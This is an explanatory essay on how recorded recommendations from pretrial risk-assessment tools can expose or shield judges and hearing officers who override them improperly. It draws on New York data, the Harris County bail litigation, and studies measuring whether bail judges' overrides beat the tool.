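# Recorded AI advice as a check on officials who override it improperly

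## What is recorded, and what counts as an improper override

Courts and government agencies increasingly give officials an automated tool's recommendation before a decision about a person, such as whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. Officials can usually reject the recommendation, and often a database records both what the tool recommended and what the official did. These records might expose officials who reject good advice for bad reasons, such as a bribe or a prejudice, but they might also give those officials an excuse. Which of these happens seems to depend a good deal on who reads the records and what they can do about them. Most of these tools are simple scoring systems, closer to a checklist than to the AI models of 2026, so the evidence is about how people behave around recorded advice and only indirectly about modern AI.

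Before a person's first court appearance in New York City, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview them, look up their criminal record and fill in a seven-item scale. The scale gives a score from 0 to 25, with higher scores meaning a better chance that the person will return to court. It also gives one of three recommendations: release on a bare promise to return, "consider all options", or no release on a promise alone. The judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer all get the result before the hearing. Suppose a man facing a gun charge scores 23. People who score 23 or 24 have a 93% chance of attending every court date, so the tool recommends release. The judge sets bail that the man cannot pay, and he goes to jail. The agency's data now include his score, the recommendation and the judge's decision together.

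Judges in New York City often override the pretrial tool's recommendations. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 pretrial decisions from 2021 to 2023. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges released the person on a promise to return to court 30% of the time and set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. For gun and other weapons charges, they followed the recommendation in 11% of cases.

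### Terms

The *principal* is the person with authority to accept or reject the advice, here the judge. The *advice record* is the stored entry of the recommendation, the principal's decision and any reason the principal gave, though the data fields that Goh and colleagues list don't include a reason. A *reviewer* is anyone who reads the advice record and can act on it, such as an appeal court, an auditor, a litigant or a superior. A *risk assessment tool*, such as New York's scale, is a scoring system that estimates how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again, and it often includes a recommendation. Some courts have a different tool that issues a *deviation alert*, an automatic warning that a draft judgment differs from those in cases the system classes as similar.

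An *override* is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not the principal had the recommendation in mind. This matters in New York, where Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges looked at the recommendations. A judge who set bail against the recommendation counts as overriding it, even if the judge never read it.

An *improper override* is one that the principal makes for a reason the law or the office forbids, such as a bribe, bias or a political instruction. In New York, for example, state law lets judges set bail to make sure that people return to court, but not because someone seems dangerous. The database records the judge's decision to jail the man with the gun charge in the same way whichever of three reasons the judge had. If the judge feared that the man would shoot somebody, the override was improper. If the judge believed that people facing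 serious charges tend to flee, he was mistaken, because New Yorkers released on violent felony charges are more likely than other defendants to come back, but he was honestly applying the right legal test. If the judge had just heard that the man had bought a one-way ticket abroad, the override corrected a bad recommendation, which is a proper use of judicial discretion.

Even the forbidden reason, danger, is not clearly separate from the permitted ones. Since 2022 the same New York statute has required judges in every case to consider, among many other factors, two that sound rather like danger: a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the alleged offense involved "serious harm".

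Arkansas handles judges' mistakes and judges' misconduct through different bodies. Under the Arkansas Judiciary's discipline rules, the disciplinary commission cannot act against a judge over a finding of fact or a reading of the law unless there was fraud, corrupt motive or bad faith. A complaint that the judge only made a mistake belongs in an appeal.

Whether an override is improper also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. A judge who takes a bribe to release someone the tool wrongly scored as a flight risk has committed a crime, even though release was the right result. An official can follow the advice improperly, too. If a judge detains a defendant out of a grudge and the tool happens to recommend against release, the entry will show only agreement. That decision would still be open to challenge under English administrative law as *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe,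 Lee and Singh, 2021) describes it, because courts there mostly ask how an official reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. Officials may not weigh irrelevant considerations, and although they may take advice, they may not hand the whole decision over to the adviser.

### Two claims about the record

A record of the advice could give reviewers a baseline and make departures from it riskier for officials. An outsider can learn very little from a bail decision on its own, because no two cases are alike and a judge can always point to some difference. A recommendation made beforehand, by the same rule for everyone, creates an expectation about that particular case. In New York, the tool recommended release for 78% of Black people and 77% of white people facing violent felony charges. Among the people it recommended for release, judges released 26% of the Black defendants and 43%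 of the white ones. The recommendations make it much harder to attribute that gap to differences in flight risk.

This evidence falls well short of showing that the overrides were improper. When Goh and colleagues controlled for other factors, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. They think judges give extra weight to old convictions and unstable housing, which the score has already counted, and they say the pattern does not necessarily mean overt racial bias. The recommendations that a reviewer compares judges against are also based partly on a guess about what judges will accept. For scores between 12 and 18, the recommendation depends on how serious the charge is, because the system was built on the assumption that judges will want more assurance before they free someone accused of violence.

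A principal who departs from the advice may have to answer for it. Sometimes the law imposes a *reason-giving duty*, which requires the principal to explain a decision. Here that usually means explaining why they departed from the advice. A judge who has no presentable reason may then find it easier to follow the tool's advice.

The rival claim is that, given the same incentives, the advice or the paperwork around it will give a principal *cover*, meaning protection from blame. A principal who follows the advice can point to a score if something goes wrong. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, describes judges using risk scores to manage their own legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressure. A principal who departs from the advice may get the same protection from a stock phrase in the paperwork.

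A stated reason can contain very little information. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) describes how judges in Cullman County, Alabama, who did not use a scoring tool, recorded their reasons by ticking boxes next to fourteen statutory factors and a fifteenth marked "Other". A federal trial court objected that a tick beside "the defendant's reputation, character, and health" does not show whether the factor counted for or against the defendant. The appeal court accepted the form in *Schultz v. Alabama* (2022), reasoning that most of the factors are either present or absent and that spoken findings would needlessly complicate the process. Such a form gives a defense lawyer very little to use in contesting the bail amount, and a judge can fill it in without revealing an improper reason.

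People also change their behavior when they know that a record exists. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records that organizations keep on their algorithmic systems, and found that some employees resisted the practice. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that most respondents to the same survey who noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them. Brandes also read 25 statements that online platforms gave, as EU law requires, to explain why they had restricted someone's content or account. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small and from a different field, and a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, but the result fits the suspicion that a duty to give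 reasons often leads to text that doesn't give any.

Both claims can be true, because the same record might frighten a judge who expects an auditor to read it and comfort one who expects a journalist to read it.

### Why the law asks for reasons

Deeks, in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual case for having judges explain criminal sentences. Reasons let the public judge whether a sentence was reasonable and let an appeal court review it. Deeks also expects worry about reversal to make judges ask how a scoring tool works before they rely on it. Smith argues that writing itself improves the decision, since a judge who has to address each factor on paper will think about factors they would skip in a one-minute oral ruling. Illinois provides some support for this. It abolished cash bail and now requires a written finding whenever a judge detains someone.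 The median hearing there went from four minutes to sixteen, and judges began to explain themselves in more detail. But the state changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the writing.

Requiring judges to explain a decision makes that decision more work, so it matters which decision they must explain. In *Brangan v. Commonwealth*, the highest court of Massachusetts required findings and a statement of reasons when a judge sets bail that will probably keep a poor defendant in jail for a long time. The Washington State Legislature instead requires judges to state on the record why they are releasing, without bail, someone accused of a violent offense. Judges can therefore save some effort by setting bail in Washington and by keeping it affordable in Massachusetts. Smith would exempt simple release from the writing requirement to make release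 the easier option. By the same logic, a duty to explain overrides makes agreeing with the tool the easier option, whether or not the tool is right.

An appeal court that has the judge's reasons can check whether the judge asked the right legal question and whether the facts support the answer. If the explanation is too thin to review, the court can ask for a better one. It can also hold the decision-maker to the reasons given at the time. When US courts review a government agency, as Brandes recounts, they consider the grounds that the agency gave when it acted and treat new ones as "post hoc rationalization". This stops an official from defending an improper override with a respectable reason found after somebody complains. Smith suggests a version for bail in which the reviewing court looks only at the reasons in the original ruling, and releases the defendant if they are boilerplate.

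None of this detects a lie. Brandes distinguishes between a record whose reasons are specific enough to use, a record that is true, and a decision that is right, and points out that a false record can pass every automatic check. A judge who took a bribe can write "strong family ties" as well as anyone, and an appeal court may find nothing wrong with it.

The duty to give written reasons can also have little effect. North Carolina's bail statute required them only to the extent that a senior local judge's policy did. In *State v. O'Neal* (1993) there was no such policy, so the appeal court found no violation. According to a study that Smith cites, only eight of every 10,000 misdemeanor cases reach an appeal, and one ends in a reversal.

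### How much an override tells a reviewer

In a made-up example, principals make 1,000 decisions and override the tool in 200 of them. Twenty of the overrides are improper. Another 10 improper decisions agree with the advice, as with the judge who has a grudge. A reviewer flags every override and reads the file. We generously assume that the reviewer always recognizes an improper decision from the file.

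Flagging every override catches 20 of the 30 improper decisions, and 10% of the flags are right. The flags are useful because an override is eight times as likely to be improper as a decision that agrees with the advice. Of the 800 decisions that agree, only 10, or 1.25%, are improper.

Then the principals work out what triggers a flag. In 15 of the 20 improper overrides, they alter the inputs so that the tool recommends what they already wanted to do, for example by falsely recording a missed court date.

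| | Honest inputs | Altered inputs in 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, each with a flag | 200 | 185 |
| Improper decisions that the flags catch | 20 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 2.7% |
| Share of agreeing decisions that are improper | 1.25% | 3.1% |

An override is now slightly less suspicious than an agreement, so the reviewer would do a little better by pulling 185 files at random. More generally, if principals disguise *k* of the 20 improper overrides, the share of flags that are correct is (20 − *k*)/(200 − *k*). This share drops below 3%, the overall rate of improper decisions, once *k* reaches 15.

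Now suppose that nobody touches the inputs, and that the prospect of a flag scares the principals in those 15 cases into following the advice for proper reasons. The reviewer again sees 185 overrides, 5 of them improper, but this time the record has cut improper decisions from 30 to 15. The flags are the same as when all 15 went ahead behind doctored inputs, so somebody has to check the inputs to tell the two outcomes apart.

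### Four questions for each case

Cobbe and colleagues and Brandes both use the scholar Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an official owes an explanation to some forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the official may face consequences. This definition and the arithmetic above raise four questions about the cases that follow.

Officials who fill in the tool's inputs or set its cut-offs can make its advice agree with them. New York judges cannot easily do this, because the agency's staff conduct the interviews and take the criminal history from the official record.

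Who must give reasons, and for which choice? A duty that falls only on overrides leaves the judge with a grudge alone.

A court, an auditor, elected politicians, colleagues or the public could read the record, and they do not all want the same thing from it. A superior who reads it may be the person who gave the improper instruction.

An appeal court can reverse a decision, but it mostly sees one case at a time. Researchers with a quarter of a million cases can see a pattern that no single appeal would reveal. Goh and colleagues could only publish the pattern they found and recommend training for the judges.

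## How overridden bail recommendations became evidence in Harris County, Texas

In Harris County, which includes Houston, a federal judge used override figures much like New York's to rule that the bail system was probably unconstitutional. Maranda Lynn ODonnell sued the county in May 2016 while she was in its jail on a misdemeanor charge. She and two other plaintiffs said they were in jail only because they were too poor to pay bail. Judge Lee Rosenthal of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas heard eight days of evidence and granted a preliminary injunction in April 2017. A preliminary injunction comes before a full trial, so the plaintiffs only had to show that they were likely to win. Her 193-page *Memorandum and Opinion Setting Out Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* explains the ruling.

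The county had two formulas for bail, which often gave different results. Its elected misdemeanor judges had written one, the bail schedule, which set an amount based only on the charge and the person's criminal record. Prosecutors wrote that amount on the charging papers as *secured* bail, which the person had to pay before leaving jail, either in full or through a nonrefundable fee to a bondsman. The other formula was a risk assessment tool, which often led to a recommendation for a *personal bond*. Someone released on a personal bond pays nothing up front and owes the money only if they miss court. A *hearing officer*, a magistrate whom the judges appointed, had the formal authority to choose between secured bail and a personal bond.

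About 50,000 people a year were arrested in the county on misdemeanor charges alone, and 40% of them stayed in jail until their cases ended.

### From points to a recommendation

Staff of the county's Pretrial Services department interviewed people for 15 to 20 minutes and scored them on 17 items. A person got a point for a violent charge, for being on probation or parole, for having missed court before, and for a prior conviction, with another point for several. Background items also added a point each, including being male, being under 30, living with someone other than a spouse or family, and lacking a high school diploma, a full-time job, a car of their own, or a landline phone. Three points or fewer meant low risk, four or five low-moderate, six or seven moderate, and eight or more high.

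A missing landline therefore counted as much as a missed court date. The district court gave the example of a 29-year-old man with a part-time job, a roommate, no car, no landline and no criminal history, who would score six. An older woman on probation with several felony convictions, a past failure to appear, an outstanding warrant and a new violent charge would get the same score.

The score alone did not determine the recommendation. Kelvin Banks, the director of Pretrial Services, testified that when items linked to poverty had pushed a score up, the standard procedure was to recommend a personal bond anyway. Staff could recommend a personal bond with standard conditions, a personal bond with stricter supervision, or "detain". They could also make no recommendation, which they did for well over a third of the people they interviewed in 2015. Texas law did not let judges order most misdemeanor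 defendants held before trial, so "detain" in practice meant setting bail high and hoping the person could not pay it.

The hearing officer received the score sheet, the references and the recommendation in one file. Hearings ran every two hours, day and night, with up to 45 people in a session. They took place by video link to a room in the jail, and each person usually got one or two minutes. Almost none had a lawyer, and the deputies and hearing officers told them to speak only when answering questions.

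### The count of refusals

Pretrial Services published an annual report showing what hearing officers did after each kind of advice.

| Pretrial Services' advice | People, 2015 | Personal bond refused, 2015 | Personal bond refused, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bond, standard conditions | 9,388 | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| Personal bond, stricter supervision | 4,816 | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| No recommendation | 11,935 | 96.9% | 95.9% |
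| "Detain" | 4,716 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

In 2015, hearing officers rejected 66.3% of the two kinds of release recommendation combined, or a little over 9,000. The opinion gives no combined figure for 2016, but the rejection rate for each kind fell by about six percentage points. When staff recommended "detain", hearing officers nearly always agreed and refused a personal bond.

The advice may still have influenced hearing officers. People recommended for release on standard conditions got a personal bond far more often than people with no recommendation, although the officers may just have noticed the same low risks that the staff did. On its website, the department asked, "Why aren't there more Personal Bonds approved?" and answered, "Good question!", which suggests that it found its own record puzzling.

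These percentages don't measure how many people went to jail. Someone refused a personal bond could still pay and leave, and about half of all misdemeanor arrestees in 2015 left on secured bail. Some approvals also did not lead to release. In 1,831 cases the hearing officer granted the bond only if staff could verify the person's references, and the data don't show how often they did. That year 798 people were granted a personal bond but stayed in jail until they paid secured bail or their case ended.

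### What the judge did with the figures

Texas law did not require hearing officers to follow the tool's recommendations. They did have to consider each person individually, weighing five factors that included ability to pay and community safety, and they testified that they did this. Rosenthal used the figures to test that testimony.

Blanca Villagomez, the chief hearing officer, said she did not and could not keep track of how often she rejected a recommendation, or of whether the people she released came back to court. Her colleague Eric Hagstette said he raised and lowered bail about equally often. But the plaintiffs' expert found from the county's data that the hearing officers as a group kept the scheduled amount in 88.9% of misdemeanor cases, and raised it about two-thirds of the time when they changed it. The county's expert put the first figure at 80.7%, and Rosenthal thought the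 difference did not matter.

The hearing officers were not judges of courts of record, so they wrote no findings. Occasionally they made a note of one to three words on the Pretrial Services form, such as "Criminal History" or "Safety". Rosenthal called these notes "cryptic" and found that they did not show that anyone had weighed the legal factors. She accepted that the officers considered the factors "in some way", but she gave their impressions less weight than the annual report. She did not believe them when they said they did not know whether secured bail would keep a given person in jail.

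Besides the statistics, Rosenthal had 2,300 video recordings of hearings, submitted by the plaintiffs, and she watched many hours of them. In the recordings, hearing officers call a bail amount "incorrect" when it differs from the schedule, then change it to match. So in most overrides of the tool, the officers were following the schedule instead. That probably made them feel safe, because an officer who refused a personal bond could point to a schedule written by the judges who had appointed him.

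Rosenthal also used the figures against the elected judges. Under federal civil rights law, a county is liable for its policies but not for a judge's decision in a single case. Pretrial Services published monthly and annual figures, so Rosenthal concluded that the judges knew hearing officers were refusing about two-thirds of the release recommendations. The judges testified that they could have changed the practice through their court rules and had chosen not to. She held that knowingly letting the practice continue amounted to county policy.

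So the judges had been reviewing the same record all along. They also saw people individually, at a later court appearance, and changed the bail in fewer than 1% of cases. All but one of the sixteen judges shared the hearing officers' view of bail, so they had little reason to treat the refusals as a problem. One of them, Paula Goodhart, testified that she would still believe secured bail was better for public safety even if a study showed that it gave people no incentive to comply.

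The injunction required the sheriff to release misdemeanor defendants who swore that they could not pay bail, if paying would have freed them. It did not require anyone to follow the tool.

### What the figures could not show

The refusal rates are good evidence of a practice, but they give little evidence of why a particular officer refused a particular person. The annual report sorted cases by outcome, with labels such as "PB denied, bond raised". In one recording, a hearing officer doubles a man's bail because he answered "yeah" instead of "yes". In another, bail rises from $5,000 to $25,000 because of the same answer. These decisions are about as clearly improper as a bail decision can be, but they would look like any other increase in a table of outcomes.

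The case of a man identified in the opinion as A. G. shows how little a reviewer can learn from a short note. Police arrested him for wielding a five-inch knife. The hearing officer refused him a personal bond because of his record in Florida, citing the safety of the community, and shouted "No!" when he asked to speak. A. G. managed to explain that the Florida matter was 25 years old and that he was finishing his exams to become a medical professional. As A. G. left, the officer joked to the prosecutor that sending him back to jail "makes me feel better". Rosenthal took the joke as clear evidence that the officer meant to detain him. A reviewer who saw only the word "Safety" on a form could not have told this hearing from a lawful one, because Texas law lets officers consider safety when setting the amount of bail but does not let them use bail simply to keep most misdemeanor defendants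 in jail. A. G. got his personal bond about seven days after his arrest, and the court saw no sign that he had since missed a hearing or been arrested again.

The tool's poverty items complicate the comparison, because a recommendation from a bad tool is a bad baseline. But they don't excuse the hearing officers for overriding recommendations to release. The scale added points for being poor, and the people in those rows were recommended for release despite those points.

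The bias does more damage in cases where the advice was to detain. Banks testified to an "unwritten custom" of recommending detention for homeless people. When a hearing officer followed such a recommendation, the advice record showed agreement, even though the lawsuit was about jailing people because they were poor. The hearing officers said they discounted high scores that came from poverty, which would have been a good reason to override. Rosenthal doubted they did this much, because only 2.9% of the personal bonds granted in 2015 went to people scored as high risk. That figure would be stronger evidence if we knew how many high-risk people had been eligible.

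The figures also leave open whether the overrides picked out people who were actually riskier, which is a separate statistical question.

The county was already planning to replace the scale with the Arnold Tool, which uses nine factors, all related to age, the current charge and criminal history. Rosenthal pointed out that hearing officers would be just as free to reject its recommendations.

### Who was making the decision

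The advice record attributed each refusal to a hearing officer. Evidence that came out after the ruling suggests that a judge had made some of these decisions in advance.

In January 2018 the State Commission on Judicial Conduct admonished three of the hearing officers. Its *Public Admonition and Order of Additional Education* for Hagstette found that he had broken the law by "strictly following directives not to issue personal bonds". He had given the commission e-mails as proof of the directives. In one, a retired hearing officer warned that granting a personal bond in a felony court "would probably get you fired". Hagstette testified that the judges could dismiss him at any time. He conceded that the law had probably allowed him to act differently, but added, "I don't know if it would have been good for my career." The commission treated the instructions as a mitigating factor but still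 called his violations willful. An appeals court later upheld all three admonitions, according to Courthouse News' *Bail Practices*.

ODonnell's case was only about misdemeanors, but the best evidence that judges instructed magistrates concerns felonies. The Associated Press (2018) described internal documents, obtained by the *Houston Chronicle*, in which 31 felony judges told magistrates to reject requests for no-cash bonds. The practice had gone on for more than a decade.

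There is less evidence for misdemeanors, and the witnesses disagree. Hagstette said that the misdemeanor judges "historically had similar rules" until August 2016, and Jill Wallace, another of the three hearing officers, told the State Commission on Judicial Conduct much the same. But the third, Joseph Licata, told the commission that the restriction concerned felony cases. In one of the e-mails, a misdemeanor judge, Diane Bull, asked hearing officers to "withhold their rulings" on release applications. That is not quite an order to refuse them, though the effect on someone waiting in jail might be similar.

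The plaintiffs' lawyers thought the county had misled them. A week after the admonitions, the law firm Susman Godfrey (2018) wrote to Rosenthal comparing the e-mails with earlier sworn statements. Bull had declared that the hearing officers were independent and that she did not supervise them. Goodhart had testified that she never told them how to do their work. The lawyers had asked for any such instructions during the case but received nothing like these e-mails, so they wanted the documents and sanctions. Lawyers for the county and the hearing officers replied that the only letter in question dated from 1995 and was no longer in effect when ODonnell sued. The firm's letter gives only one side's accusation.

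The 66.3% figure is for 2015, when, according to Hagstette, the misdemeanor judges' rules still applied. In August 2016 the judges wrote to the hearing officers reminding them that they had full discretion, and refusals for that year fell slightly. This would be consistent with the hearing officers having been under orders. But in the same month the judges also cut the number of references a person needed from two to one and told hearing officers to favor personal bonds for twelve minor offenses, so the fall has other possible explanations.

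Felony judges gave instructions and hearing officers followed them, but whether instructions also explain the misdemeanor refusals is still disputed. If they do, the override figures measured obedience more than anyone's judgment about the defendant, and the refusals were improper because an official had handed the decision to someone else. Rosenthal did not need the e-mails to hold the elected judges responsible, since she had already held that knowing about the practice and leaving it in place was enough. *11 Current, Ex-Houston Judges Knocked For Bail Practices* (Casady, 2019) reported that the commission also admonished 11 current and former trial judges in August 2019 for barring personal bonds.

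### The appeal, the settlement and the monitor

Hearing officers did not immediately change their behavior after losing in court. The Texas Observer described numerous cases in which they still refused personal bonds to poor people, including homeless people with mental illness. The injunction required these people's release after 24 hours anyway, so the refusals only meant that they left without the supervision that comes with a personal bond. Concern for public safety does not easily explain this. Hearing officers may have refused so that the sheriff would have to answer for the releases.

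In 2018 the federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, upheld most of Rosenthal's ruling but found the injunction too broad. Rosenthal had held that due process required a written statement of the evidence and reasons whenever secured bail would keep a poor person in jail. The appeals court agreed that hearing officers had to make a reasoned decision, with reasons specific to the person, but it did not require them to write those reasons down. It thought that, with some 50,000 misdemeanor arrests a year, the burden would do more harm than good. Officers therefore have to explain out loud why they are requiring bail that the person cannot afford, whatever the tool recommended.

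An election then replaced many of the people who had defended the old system. In January 2019 the newly elected judges voted for rules that would severely limit cash bail for misdemeanors (Casady, 2019, *Houston Judges OK Plan To Strictly Limit Use Of Cash Bail*). Later that year the parties settled the case through a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and an outside monitor now reports on whether the county is complying.

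The settlement dealt with most overrides by removing the hearing officer's decision. In its latest report, from March 2026, the ODonnell Monitor (2026) finds that most people arrested for misdemeanors now leave jail promptly on unsecured bail without waiting for a hearing, so a hearing officer has no recommendation to reject. Hearing officers still decide cases that might endanger the public, such as those involving repeat drunk driving, family violence, earlier bond violations and outstanding warrants, and they still have all their old options in those cases, including secured bail.

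The ODonnell Monitor (2021) noted that defense lawyers now represent people at those bail hearings, where previously they had no defense. A spoken reason is more useful when a lawyer is present to challenge it. Under the current practice, A. G. would have had a lawyer to speak for him.

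## Whether bail judges' overrides were any good in a large US city

The Harris County figures don't show whether the people refused release were riskier than their scores suggested. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines that question using 37,855 bail decisions made by 62 judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

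The city's tool adds up points for things like age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

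Overrides in this city are easier to evaluate than most. The law let judges consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so there is a clear measure of how well a judge did. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working at similar times saw similar people. The judges also generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report that the researchers could collect.

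### The outcomes nobody can see

When a judge releases someone whom the tool recommended detaining, anyone can check later whether that person came back to court. But nobody can know what a person would have done if the judge detained them against the tool's recommendation. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that detained people might not have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have known things that the tool did not take into account. If a judge detained a man because he had threatened a witness, other men with his score are a poor guide to what he would have done.

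Making no assumption about how detained people would have behaved doesn't work either. Angelova and colleagues supposed first that none of them would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

A second complication is that judges can override a tool without disagreeing with it about who is risky. A strict judge might accept the tool's ranking of defendants but want to detain more of them. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

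### How lenient judges fill the gap

That comparison required the misconduct rate for everyone in the lowest-scoring 80%, including the people judges had detained. The researchers estimated that rate from differences between judges.

In an invented example, every judge gets 1,250 defendants at random, and 1,000 of them have low scores. Judge A releases 800 of the low scorers and Judge B releases 900.

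| | Low scorers released | Misconduct among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 800 of 1,000 | 80 | 10% |
| Judge B | 900 of 1,000 | 99 | 11% |
| Estimate for a judge who releases them all | 1,000 of 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The two judges started with similar people, so we can draw a line through their results and extend it to a judge who releases all 1,000. That gives a misconduct rate of 12%, although no judge released everyone. Following the tool at an 80% release rate should give the same result, because it would mean releasing the 1,000 low scorers, who are 80% of the 1,250 defendants.

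Judge C also releases 1,000 of her 1,250 defendants, but she detains some low scorers and releases some high scorers instead. If 150 of the people she releases commit misconduct, her misconduct rate is 15%. The effect of her overrides is her misconduct rate minus the tool's at the same release rate, or 15% − 12% = 3 percentage points, so they do harm. If only 100 committed misconduct, the effect would be −2 points, and her overrides would be better than the tool's recommendations.

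The real study did the same with a line through all 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a range of score cut-offs to compare every judge with the tool, then adjusted for the luck in each judge's results. They assumed the line was straight, but they didn't have to extend it very far, because many judges released nearly all of the low scorers. In one check, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the people even that judge had detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

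### Most judges did worse than the tool

In the main estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16% of the people released. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That last figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

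In the invented example, the misconduct rate rises as judges release more people, as it should if judges can tell who is risky and release those people last. In the real city, the rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues estimated that if judges had released everybody, 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people they actually released. Taken literally, this means the judges detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released. The difference is about the size of the estimate's margin of error, so it may not be real, but even no difference would mean that the judges jailed 17% of defendants without managing to pick out the riskier ones.

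The judges compared slightly worse with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, which lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points and did better than 95% of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a more cautious estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who used different bail data and assumed less about what judges were trying to achieve. He found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90%, but the estimates seem to depend a good deal on the assumptions.

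The 90% also refers to judges' averages, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides. The researchers couldn't reliably tell which group a particular judge belonged to, because the estimates for individual judges were too noisy. But performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges weren't just luck. An auditor could use these results to argue that the city's overrides were mostly poor, but it would be unfair to use them to discipline any one judge.

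### What the better judges did differently

To compare good and bad judges, Angelova and colleagues called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. This definition of high skill is generous, since some of those judges probably did worse than the tool too.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, so the override rate, the easiest thing to calculate from an advice record, didn't show whether a judge's overrides were any good. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor didn't predict skill either. But former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

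Low-skill and high-skill judges treated the tool's inputs similarly but differed in how they used the rest of the report. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had an out-of-state address or no phone number, though neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which does predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, while high-skill judges used supervision and drug treatment more.

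Low-skill judges also seemed to overreact to bad news. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates barely changed.

### Other tools and other officials

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that seems at first to contradict all this. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool based on age and criminal history. The advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the tool automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

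Randomization solves most of the problem of missing outcomes. The cases with and without advice involved similar people, so the researchers could count how many people in each group behaved after the judge released them and how many did not. Any difference in these counts between the groups must come from the advice.

The Dane County tool did badly mainly because it was too strict. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge set it in about a quarter, and many of the extra defendants would have behaved if released. To remove this kind of difference, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool at the same release rate. A judge could be worse than a tool at ranking defendants by risk and still make better decisions than a tool with a badly chosen cut-off, so both results may be right. A reviewer who treats every departure from a strict tool as an error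 will blame judges for correcting the tool's strictness. The Dane County results are also provisional. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) described them in the preprint as an illustration of their method, using interim data on 1,891 cases.

Parole officers in Georgia appear to have done better than the bail judges. They receive a recommended level of supervision based on a risk score from 1 to 10, and can choose a stricter or looser level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were near a cut-off. Stricter overrides were associated with a drop of 5 to 8 percentage points in new arrests over three years. Looser overrides made no clear difference to new arrests, which suggests that officers could spend less effort on those people without much risk.

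Everyone in the Georgia study was out of prison, so the researchers could see whether they were arrested again. But the researchers could not see what would have happened under the other level of supervision. The drop might mean that officers spotted people who needed closer attention, or just that closer supervision helps whoever gets it. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers chose riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit is probably larger. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because the people whom officers moved to stricter supervision had fewer past arrests for felonies overall, for drugs and for property crime, though they had more for violent crime. Powell also works for the agency whose officers they studied.

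The same doubt applies to the high-skill bail judges. They ordered more treatment and supervision, so some of their apparent skill at predicting misconduct may have come from preventing it.

Results for federal probation officers are closer to those for the bail judges. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, by Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, examined cases in which officers changed the risk level a tool had assigned. According to the paper's subtitle, they did so "without any improvements in prediction".

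### A bad override need not be a corrupt one

None of these studies shows that an official acted improperly. A judge who detains people for having no phone may simply be wrong about what predicts misconduct. Tiredness can also lead to poor overrides. A survey summarized in Colorado Probation's *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* linked officers' emotional exhaustion to departures from their assessment tools.

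Misconduct rates are also a poor way to detect bribes. The averages in Angelova and colleagues imply that about 70% of the people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain had no misconduct. Suppose a judge with a typical caseload of about 600 took bribes to release ten such people. About seven of them would have no misconduct, and the other three would raise the judge's misconduct rate by a fraction of a percentage point. Misconduct rates often differed by several points between judges with the same release rate.

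Angelova and colleagues considered whether the low-skill judges were pursuing a goal that the law forbids. They repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges still did worse than the tool. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from judges favoring one of these groups. This analysis would not detect favors to particular people, because those would be spread across all the groups.

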